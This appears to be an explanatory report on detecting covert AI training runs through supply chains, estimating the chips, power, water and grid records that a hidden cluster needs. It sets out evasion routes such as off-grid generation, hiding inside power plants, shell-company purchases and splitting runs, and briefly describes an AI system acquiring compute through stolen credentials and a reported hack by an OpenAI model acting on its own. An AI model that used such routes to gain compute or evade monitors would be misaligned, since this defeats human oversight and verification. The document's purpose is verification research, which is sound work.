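# Can Physical Supply Chains Reveal Covert AI Training or Resource Acquisition?

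## What is a covert training run, and what would count as detecting one?

In a covert training run, a developer trains a large AI model and conceals the training from an authority or treaty partner entitled to know about it. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, done on physical machines in buildings that draw electricity and give off heat. AI governance researchers have therefore asked whether outsiders could discover a concealed run through its supply chain, meaning the chips, electrical transformers, cooling equipment and construction work it requires, and the records these leave. The same question arises for an AI system that gathers computing power without its operator's permission.

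Hardware is appealing to track partly because the alternatives are weak. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to an outside party, and data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips are physical and countable, and they come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. There is therefore good reason to think that somebody could find the machines, but it would be harder to tell what they are doing.

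### Training runs and data centers

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model from data. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set to random values. Chips pass a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this many thousands of times, and the result is a file of weights. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and it often happens on the same kinds of chips in the same buildings.

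Compute is the computing power used or available for AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centers. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A real run achieves only a fraction of that maximum, called its utilization. At 40% utilization, a single H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which some American laws and bills begin to apply. Since chips differ in speed, analysts usually express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same compute.

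Developers divide the work of a training run among the chips of a cluster, a group connected so that they can work on one task. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips have to exchange results repeatedly during the run. A slow link can hold up all the chips, so developers prefer to pack them close together. Distributed training gives up some of that closeness by spreading one run over several sites linked by a network. This matters for concealment because a few small sites are harder to notice than one big one.

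*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. It adds that a practical monitoring scheme might set the threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips, because the leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

A data center gives such a cluster steady electricity, fast networking, a secure building, and cooling. The chips need cooling because they turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. An operator who wants power from the grid files an interconnection request, which is an application to a utility or grid operator to connect a large new load or power plant. An operator can also generate electricity on site, and that power may never pass through a utility's meter.

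### Three kinds of hider

A company would struggle to hide anything physical from its regulator, because it buys its power, chips and land from suppliers, and a regulator with legal powers can ask them for records. It would do better to leave the buildings in plain view and misreport the work done there, or to rent computing power in another country, a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board also mentions.

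A state hiding a training run from a treaty partner may control the utility, the customs office, the land registry and the press. The partner then has to rely on national technical means (satellites and other ways of monitoring a state without its cooperation) and whatever access the treaty grants. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a state could try to evade this monitoring by building underground, pumping waste heat into a large body of water, putting the data center inside a power plant, buying through shell companies or making its own chips.

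A covert project is an AI development effort hidden from whoever is entitled to know about it. A government may shelter a company's covert project, which can blur the line between company and state. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. A host government should usually notice a violation on its own territory before any foreign inspector does, so its failure to report one can count as a sign of complicity.

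An AI system acquiring compute without its operator's permission would probably start with machines that other people own, through stolen credentials, rented accounts or spare capacity on its developer's own cluster. This would involve no construction or transformer orders. It would leave traces in account logs, invoices and network traffic, and the people who hold those records would want to find the intruder, whereas a secretive state would want to keep its records hidden. Legislators are already aware of this possibility. In July 2026, members of the US House proposed a "kill switch" bill after a hack by an OpenAI model acting on its own, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). But a break-in is different from accumulating computing power, so the incident is weak evidence of what accumulation would look like from outside.

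### Four findings that are easy to confuse

A headline about a "secret AI project" could rest on any of four findings, and they need different evidence.

| Finding | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A large facility exists | Satellite and infrared images, building and water permits, interconnection requests, electricity use | Whether it is an AI site, an ordinary data center, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory |
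| It holds AI chips | Customs and sales records, large payments, chip location tracking, inspections | What the chips are computing, and for whom |
| The chips are training a model | Patterns in power draw, data traffic between chips, activity logs on the chips, staff testimony | How large the run is and whether anyone approved it |
| The training breaks a rule | Declarations checked against measured computing, tests of the model, license records, staff testimony | How the authority should respond |

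Most of the physical supply chain provides evidence about the facility and its chips rather than the training run. Wasil and colleagues similarly distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs, and they are cautious about inferring the second from the first. A site's total energy use could in principle reveal a run, since it gives a rough estimate of the FLOP performed, but they expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Even inspectors inside the building would probably need chips that keep activity logs to identify a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues likewise write of "a large leap" from locating a data center to determining its use. For their scheme, they prefer counting AI compute to counting electricity, because electricity has so many other uses.

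Human sources are the exception, because one well-placed employee could supply all four findings. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and 1,254 in Google's first Gemini paper, and those lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers. Baker and colleagues are unsure how far to rely on human sources. A violator could keep the group small and closely watched, and AI systems that do more of the engineering would shrink it further.

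Investigators don't have to establish the findings in the order of the table. A leaked training log could prove that a run took place without showing where. A more common problem is probably that people treat a big building with many chips as proof of a forbidden run, when companies also build such places to serve customers.

### Known sites and hidden sites

Baker and colleagues give the most useful map of where an undeclared run could be. They assume a scheme in which organizations confidentially report the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Part of the monitor's job is then to check that the reported uses are accurate and comply with the rules. The rest is to check that nothing is missing from the reports, and here the authors separate two possibilities:

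- **Undeclared use of known clusters.** The owner has reported the cluster, but some of its work is missing from the reports. The main technical remedy is compute accounting, which means checking that the reported jobs add up to all the computing the cluster could have done.
- **Use of hidden clusters.** Nobody has reported the chips at all. They may stand in an undeclared site of their own or in a concealed room of a declared one, or they may be scattered over many places. Here the monitor has to find the chips, or show that none have gone missing since they left the factory.

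Supply-chain evidence helps mostly in detecting hidden clusters. A forbidden training run in a declared data center needs no new building or power line, and no chips diverted to a buyer or place other than the one reported to the seller or government.

This would be a minor gap if hiders chose at random between the two routes, but a sensible hider chooses the safer one. Baker and colleagues therefore put the chance that a whole scheme catches a violation at roughly the chance at its weakest point:

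P(detection) ≈ min(P(known clusters), P(hidden clusters))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors would find a hidden cluster 90% of the time but would notice undeclared work in a known cluster only 30% of the time. The hider would use the known cluster, so the scheme would work about 30% of the time, even with better satellites for finding hidden clusters. The formula is a heuristic. It ignores differences in cost between the routes, and a hider could also split the work into violations that each stay below the limit. The paper suggests countering this by setting a lower limit for each route, for example half the overall limit.

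They also make tracing chips from manufacture to destruction one of their main mechanisms for finding hidden clusters. They treat satellite images, open-source reporting and suppliers' records only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. Wasil and colleagues rate national technical means somewhat more highly, as a valuable starting point for finding large AI infrastructure. The disagreement seems to be mostly about who is hiding the cluster, since a company that needs planning permission is much easier to detect than a government willing to pay for a tunnel.

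### Early enough to act on

Detecting a covert training run after it ends may be of little use. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy and move elsewhere, so closing the data center does not recover it. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are reliable and that appear before the violator gains any meaningful advantage.

Physical evidence of a covert training run can appear earlier than evidence of the training itself. A large data center usually takes a year or more to plan and build, so permits, grid applications and earthworks can appear long before the first computation. Evidence of the training itself cannot exist until the run has started, when there may be only months left before it ends. Construction gives no warning of undeclared use of a known site, because the site was finished long before.

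How much proof an authority needs depends on how it intends to respond. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, and finally a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. An unexplained building with a very large power supply could justify the milder responses, even though it wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a model. If the owner then refuses to cooperate, the refusal can count against them, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

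### What the law limits today

At present, there are few rules that a training run could break. The main laws in Europe and the United States require developers to report on large training runs and manage their risks, but they do not cap the size of a run.

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The model's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty can begin at the planning stage, since developers allocate computing power in advance. A project whose developer failed to notify the Commission would be covert in a clear legal sense.

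California's law covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of models using more than 10²⁶ operations (JD Supra). New York has a similar law. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 and added a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and its audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

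US export controls come closer to a limit on quantity, although they restrict access to chips rather than training. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H100s. The rule adds together data centers that operate as a linked whole, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster among several buildings.

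Stronger limits exist only as proposals. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register with the US Commerce Department and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development when a catastrophic risk is imminent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would go much further, pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, banning superintelligence outright, and punishing violators with up to 20 years in prison. Companies would also have to submit plans before development begins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Another bill would halt the construction of AI data centers, according to the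 Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Violations of that bill would be far easier to see, because they would involve constructing a building.

Agreements between states cover even less. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November their presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement restricts training. For now, a state that hides a training run from a treaty partner is hypothetical, as is the FLOP limit that inspectors would have to show it had exceeded.

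## How many chips and how much power and water does a large training run need?

Anyone who knows how many FLOP a training run takes, and how long it lasts, can estimate its physical footprint with simple arithmetic. The number of chips is the total work divided by the work one chip gets through in the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds)

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply, in 90 days on Nvidia H100s. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the developer needs about 32,150 chips.

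The power follows from a second formula:

power = chips × power per chip

The power per chip has to include a share of the server around it, with its ordinary processors, memory and fans. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. At that rate the run draws about 39 MW. Since everything scales in proportion, other cases are easy to work out:

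| Training run on H100s at 40% utilization | Chips | Power at 1.2 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 39 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days | 320,000 | 390 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in one year | 8,000 | 10 MW |

The smallest run in the table, the size at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, needs only 4 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, so a run of that size could fit inside many existing buildings.

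Stretching a three-month run over a year cuts the chips and power it needs to a quarter, although the total energy stays the same. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, the largest runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. It says a run of more than about nine months is probably a mistake, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. A state that isn't in a hurry might accept that risk, but monitors would have four times as long to notice the run.

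### What the simple estimate leaves out

The 1.2 kW figure comes from a server's data sheet, so it omits the network equipment between servers and the cooling of the building. Epoch AI adds 14% for the network equipment. It then multiplies the total by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for other operators, to cover cooling, lighting and electrical losses at peak load. By these figures, a cluster of 32,000 H100s needs a building with 53 to 62 MW of capacity.

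The average draw would be lower. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity, partly because of idle time and maintenance, which would put the average here at 32 to 49 MW. So 39 MW is a reasonable guess at the average draw, but the owner would have to build more capacity than that.

The number format the developer uses can matter more than any of this. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and nearly twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI believes that most of the largest runs now use the 8-bit format. With that format and the same 40% utilization, the developer would need only about 16,000 H100s, and the servers would draw just under 20 MW. An outsider who assumes the wrong format will therefore be off by about a factor of two, even if every other assumption is correct.

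Newer chips reduce the footprint further. Nvidia's Blackwell generation accounts for most new spending on AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Its GB200 system holds 72 chips in one rack. Each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and draws about 1.2 kW on its own. To estimate power for the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's draw by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building, a combined factor of 2.44.

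The run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days then takes about 6,400 Blackwell chips in 90 racks, and the whole facility needs about 19 MW. H100s using the same 8-bit format would need 31 MW, with the same allowances for the building. If utilization were only 30%, the Blackwell run would take about 8,600 chips and 25 MW.

### Energy, water and floor space

At 39 MW, the original H100 run uses about 84 GWh in 90 days, roughly what 8,000 American homes use in a year. xAI's Grok 4 provides a rough check on the formulas. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy for its final training with a year's supply for a town of 4,000 Americans. The comparison appears to count all the energy the residents use, including fuel and industry, at roughly 80,000 kWh per person, or about 320 GWh in total. Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for which the formulas give 210 GWh in 8-bit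 and 420 GWh in 16-bit, so the formulas seem about right.

The site's water use depends on how it removes heat. In evaporative cooling, each liter of water that evaporates from the cooling towers carries away about 2.4 megajoules. Removing all 39 MW of heat this way would evaporate about 1.4 million liters a day, or some 126 million liters over the run, enough to fill about 50 Olympic swimming pools. Operators also drain some water from the towers to stop minerals building up, which could add a quarter or more to the total.

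A closed-loop system recirculates its coolant. Ostrovsky explains that modern data centers pass liquid through metal plates that absorb heat from the servers, and the liquid then transfers the heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. If fans cool that water by blowing air over sealed pipes, the site needs an initial fill of water and very little afterward, but it needs more electricity and outdoor equipment because air removes heat less efficiently. A developer's brochure may use "closed loop" to describe only the coolant inside the building, while the outer stream still evaporates.

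So the same training run could consume more than 100 million liters of water or almost none, and low water use is poor evidence that a site is small. Figures for water flow can also be mistaken for water consumption. Epoch AI describes a permit for Google's Omaha data center that gives the cooling towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is the rate at which water circulates through the towers. Evaporating about 1,400 gallons per minute, or 1% of that flow, would be enough to remove the corresponding 210 MW of heat.

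The chips take up little room. With eight H100s in a server and four servers in a rack, the original run needs about 1,000 racks. At three square meters per rack, including the aisles, they would cover 3,000 square meters, less than half a soccer field. The 90 Blackwell racks would fit on a tennis court. Transformers, generators and cooling units would take up more space than the racks, and most would stand outdoors.

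The cost is harder to keep small. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center has a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power used by computing equipment, excluding cooling. At that rate, the H100 version would cost about $1.7 billion and the Blackwell version about $0.5 billion. About two thirds of the capital cost is for servers and networking.

### The largest runs and sites of 2026

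For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The first model it knows of above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and the largest run in its published findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's more recent GPT-6 Astra.

These numbers are uncertain because developers rarely publish them. When Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Still, 10²⁷ FLOP is a reasonable figure for the largest runs in 2026, and runs of 10²⁶ FLOP are no longer exceptional.

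The largest data centers have far more computing capacity than a 90-day run of that size would need. The table below gives Epoch AI's figures for four of the largest sites and adds the time each would take to perform 10²⁷ FLOP if all its chips worked on one run in 8-bit format at 40% utilization.

| Site and owner | IT power | Compute | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1.11 million H100e | 13 days |
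| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | 824 MW | 1.02 million H100e | 14 days |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million H100e | 18 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million H100e | 19 days |

The estimate for Colossus 2 is the least certain of these. Epoch AI elsewhere gives its capacity as 1.5 million H100e, which would shorten the run to about 10 days.

Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size that California regulates, in less than a day and a half, or in 90 days with 1.5% of its chips. If a monitor relies on compute accounting at declared sites, an error of 2% at the largest site would be enough to miss such a run.

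A separate hidden building for the same run would also be small, needing only about 60 MW even with H100s. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, but it warns that many sites below 100 MW could be missing. It estimates that its list covers only 46% of the world's AI compute (90% interval: 30% to 79%). The building might not take long to construct either. According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

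A state could also do a large training run at a site much smaller than the largest American data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The Horinger site could still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two or three weeks.

A covert project could need more compute than these examples, because developers also spend compute on experiments and on models they never release. Ostrovsky reports that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If a covert developer worked the same way, a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would imply at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, enough to occupy 32,000 H100s for a year instead of 90 days. But the developer could avoid hiding much of this compute by copying a published recipe, or by experimenting openly and concealing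 only the final run.

### The same model needs less each year

These examples all hold the number of FLOP fixed. A government may care more about what a model can do, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. According to Scher and Thiergart, better training methods cut the FLOP required to about a third each year, a trend they call algorithmic efficiency. By their reckoning, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. They also use a rate for hardware, with chips delivering about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. Together, the two rates cut the power needed for a fixed capability by a factor of 4.8 a year.

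The hardware rate may be too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of whole systems grew by a factor of only 1.34 a year. More recently, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If both trends are right, computing per watt at the largest sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is between the other two rates. This estimate relies on a handful of record-setting sites over two years, so it could easily be off.

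The rate for algorithms is probably less certain, since nobody can read it off a data sheet. Estimates depend on which capability researchers hold fixed and how they measure it. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a finished model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Inference prices are weak evidence of the right rate for training, but this wide range is a reason to distrust any single number.

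The next table therefore compares Scher and Thiergart's rates with a deliberately slow case, in which algorithms improve by a factor of 2 each year (an assumption for illustration) and hardware by a factor of 1.34.

| Years later | Power for the same capability, at 3× and 1.6× a year | At 2× and 1.34× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 MW | 39 MW |
| 1 | 8 MW | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.7 MW | 5.4 MW |
| 3 | 0.35 MW | 2 MW |

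The two cases differ sixfold by the third year, but in both, the power requirement falls by a factor of ten within about two and a half years.

A group hiding a training run gains nothing from better hardware if it is stuck with old or smuggled chips, and it may learn of better methods late if it is cut off from the leading laboratories. But Scher and Thiergart point out that algorithmic progress comes mostly from research and engineering, which AI systems may come to automate fairly early. Progress could then be faster than a factor of 3 per year.

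Better algorithms are a problem for laws that set their limits in FLOP. They reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, though not the number of chips needed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, then in two years a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. A monitor still looking for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss it.

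### The best model needs more each year

Better chips and algorithms also help developers with a lot of compute, who use the savings to train still more capable models. Scher and Thiergart call this opposing effect the "performance effect". They suggest that if a policy concerns only the highest capabilities at a given time, watching those with large amounts of compute may be enough.

So far the leading developers have more than spent their savings. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Their power demand has grown more slowly, by about 2.2 times a year, because chips became more efficient and developers let their runs last longer. The rates given earlier fit together well here:

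5 ÷ (1.6 for efficiency × 1.4 for longer runs) ≈ 2.2

If the trend holds, the largest single runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, so developers may have to link several data centers for one run.

The growth is uneven. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was under pressure to release it quickly. If the estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are both correct, OpenAI's training compute grew nearly fiftyfold in about three and a half years. That is about threefold a year, well below the trend for the field.

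A covert project would therefore be much more visible if it were trying to lead than if it were following. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days on Blackwell chips takes a facility of about 190 MW, and a developer trying to beat the leaders next year will probably need more. At Scher and Thiergart's rates, a developer matching that model a year later would need only about 40 MW, or 8 MW after two years.

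## Can electricity use, grid requests and transformer orders expose a hidden cluster?

A 40 MW cluster is easy to find in some electricity records, but an analyst who has only regional or national totals cannot pick it out. On a regional grid carrying 10 GW, it accounts for 0.4% of the load. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts transmission losses at a few percent, several times the size of the cluster, and a hot afternoon can change demand by more than that. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have used China's electricity consumption to question its reported GDP growth, but such a check only catches errors that are large relative to a whole economy.

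The local utility is much better placed to notice a hidden cluster. In Parshall's description of the American grid, a distribution substation typically serves several neighborhoods and handles 10 to 100 MW, and each feeder line leaving it carries about 6 MW. A 40 MW cluster would use the full capacity of about seven feeders. The utility would probably have to build a substation for it, so its engineers would know about the load long before anyone switched it on, though not necessarily what it was for.

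### From the first request to the first bill

A developer normally begins by filing an interconnection request with the location, size and start date of the load. The utility then studies whether its lines and transformers can carry the load without overheating or destabilizing the grid, and what new equipment it needs. Once the developer has signed a contract and paid a deposit, contractors build the substation and install the transformers. Metered electricity use is low during construction and testing, then jumps when the chips start running.

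| Step | Who holds the record | Can outsiders see it? | Rough time before operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | Utility, sometimes the grid operator | Usually only as part of a regional total | 2–5 years |
| Grid study | Utility, sometimes the grid operator | Rarely, though major upgrades appear in public grid plans | 1–4 years |
| Transformer order | Manufacturer and buyer | Rarely | 2–4 years |
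| Substation construction | Utility, contractors, permitting authorities | Often | 1–2 years |
| Metered use | Utility | No | A few months, during testing |

The times are rough and apply to new connections in the United States. A developer who takes over a closed factory or smelter may inherit a large enough connection and can then skip most of the steps. The remaining signs are a change of account holder and a load that looks different from the old one.

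The technical part of a grid request is hard to fake. If a developer asked for 10 MW and then drew 40 MW, the utility's protective equipment would probably cut the supply. But the utility's engineers can assess the request without knowing who is behind the applicant or what the servers will compute. Developers of ordinary data centers often apply through companies with uninformative names, and utilities sign confidentiality agreements with them. American grid operators publish lists of the individual power plants waiting to connect, but for large customers they mostly publish totals.

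The warning period could also get shorter. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, proposed in November 2026 to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A faster process would leave an investigator less time between the first record and the first computation.

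### Requests that never become buildings

*The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) puts planned data center capacity in PJM's region at 48.5 GW, about 30% of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. A 40 MW project is less than 0.1% of that planned capacity. A list of requests is also a poor guide to what developers will build, because they may propose the same project to several utilities before deciding where to build it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, has warned that these duplicates lead to double counting. PJM now screens requests for duplicates and for how likely the projects are to go ahead.

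Duplicate and speculative requests waste an investigator's time but don't hide a cluster very well, because an investigator with the full list can check each address, and most of the speculative projects will turn out to be empty fields. The list will probably also become more accurate, since utilities have their own reasons to remove speculative requests. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs for large customers and other measures intended to do this. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy has urged PJM to track continuously whether each project enters service, shrinks or is canceled, so that the right customers are charged for new power plants. The same tracking would expose a developer who withdrew a request and then completed the building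 and powered it with its own generators.

A plausible cover story is a bigger problem. A covert project could request power as a battery factory or an ordinary cloud data center, and it would then look like any of the hundreds of legitimate projects on the list.

### Transformers and gas turbines

A large data center needs at least one large transformer to lower the voltage of the electricity it receives from the transmission line. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, and one can weigh tens of tons, so it may need a special permit to travel by road. Demand exceeds supply. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that in the second quarter of 2025 the average American wait was 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects power plants to the grid.

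These long waits mean that a record exists early, but the record is not very informative. A 40 MW cluster needs one or two transformers of about 50 megavolt-amperes, the size that utilities install in ordinary substations. Utilities also order in bulk and keep spares, so a manufacturer may know that a utility bought ten units but not where each one went. Factories, hospitals, railways and wind farms buy similar equipment. China makes its own transformers, so a foreign government would learn nothing about a Chinese site from trade records.

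The situation is similar for gas turbines. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the world's large ones. GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, around four years of production at the rate it planned for 2026. A monitor could fairly easily ask three companies for their customer lists, but a 40 MW site would account for only 0.05% of GE Vernova's backlog, and it doesn't need a large turbine. It could run on one or two small turbines or several piston engines. More companies make these, and developers can also rent them or buy them second-hand.

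Baker and colleagues suggest a more promising use of suppliers' records, looking at several kinds of equipment together. Data centers have many specialized components besides chips. Cold-storage companies buy chillers, and hospitals buy backup generators, but few customers other than data centers order large chillers, dozens of backup generators, battery systems and server racks for the same address. An investigator would need the cooperation of several suppliers to match these orders. A company hiding from its regulator could slow the work by buying through different subsidiaries, but it could not prevent it, because the regulator can demand the documents.

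### Power generated on site

A utility's meter doesn't record power that a cluster generates on site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that generating power off the grid makes concealment relatively straightforward at any scale, and that policies encouraging developers to bring their own generation may make off-grid power look normal. This shift has already begun, and major technology companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need, according to Sofi.

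Accounting rules can hide on-site power even at sites that are connected to the grid. PJM defines "behind-the-meter generation" as a unit that delivers energy to a customer without using the transmission system or, in most cases, the local distribution lines (quoted in FERC, 2026). PJM has let customers subtract this output from their load without limit when it calculates transmission charges, so a site that used 45 MW and generated 40 MW could count as a 5 MW customer. According to the National Law Review, FERC has now accepted a 50 MW threshold for these rules and lets PJM leave backup generators out of the calculation. This should make the largest sites easier to see in PJM's accounts, but probably not a 40 MW site.

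"Relatively straightforward" seems too strong, however, because generators need fuel. If the 40 MW came from gas engines or small turbines that turn 38% of the fuel's energy into electricity, they would burn about 240,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day, enough to need a sizable pipeline connection and a contract with a gas supplier. Diesel generators would need about 240,000 liters a day, or seven tanker trucks arriving every day for three months. Solar panels would need no fuel, but they would cover around three square kilometers and need a very large set of batteries. Each way of avoiding the grid would therefore leave other evidence, and the generators also need air permits and show up in satellite images.

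An existing power plant may be the best place to hide a cluster, and Wasil and colleagues list this as a way to evade energy monitoring. The plant already burns fuel and has transmission lines and cooling. A 40 MW cluster would consume 4% of the output of a 1 GW plant. An investigator could look for it by comparing the fuel the plant burned with the electricity it sold, but would need to know the plant's efficiency to within a few percent, which the owner knows but a foreign government may not.

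### How small a load can a utility find?

A 40 MW load is so large that the utility hardly needs a special method to find it. Parshall asks how small a site the method could detect, because a developer might split a training run over hundreds of small sites. The smallest site in the analysis has 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen is the most that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow outside monitored facilities.

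Sixteen H100s with their servers draw about 16 kW in practice, and cooling brings that to about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so even this tiny site uses as much as about 20 homes. It would overload or nearly overload the transformer on a typical residential street, and it would need air conditioning year-round. Parshall concludes that a utility could rule out homes and look only at commercial and industrial customers.

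A utility has two ways to look. One is an energy balance, which compares the power entering a branch of the grid with the power that customers' meters record:

unexplained power = power entering the branch − sum of customers' meters − expected losses

Engineers divide the difference into technical losses, which come from resistance in cables and transformers, and non-technical losses, which *EnThM* (2026) lists as theft, faulty meters and unmetered uses such as street lighting. The difference can be measured very precisely. Parshall examined measurements from the Caltech campus, where two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. After subtracting the known loads, the remaining noise was 3.6 to 5.3 kW, so a 26 kW site switching on stood out even in the daytime. A campus is easier to monitor this way than a city. Parshall found no public data from the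 cruder instruments that utilities use at the start of their feeder lines, and has not yet measured how precisely those instruments can detect a change.

An energy balance exposes someone who steals electricity, but not a covert project that pays its bills, because the project's meter records everything it uses. The utility has to look for an unusual customer instead. One useful measure is the load factor, a customer's average load divided by its peak load. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while AI chips run around the clock and come close to 1. A developer could imitate a normal business by running the chips only half the time, but would then need twice as many chips or twice as long.

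Parshall estimates that 943,000 American commercial buildings, 16% of the total, have an average load above 25 kW. The number that also have a very flat load is much less certain. Among buildings averaging more than 50 kW, 6 out of 796 in one set of real measurements had a typical load factor above 0.9. In a national model of the building stock, about 7.5 out of 492,000 did. If those shares held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,100 to visit according to the measurements and 14 according to the model. The true number could be well below 7,100, because the measurements come from whichever buildings happened to share data. But the method depends on false alarms being rare, and a 500-fold gap between the two estimates leaves it unclear whether they are.

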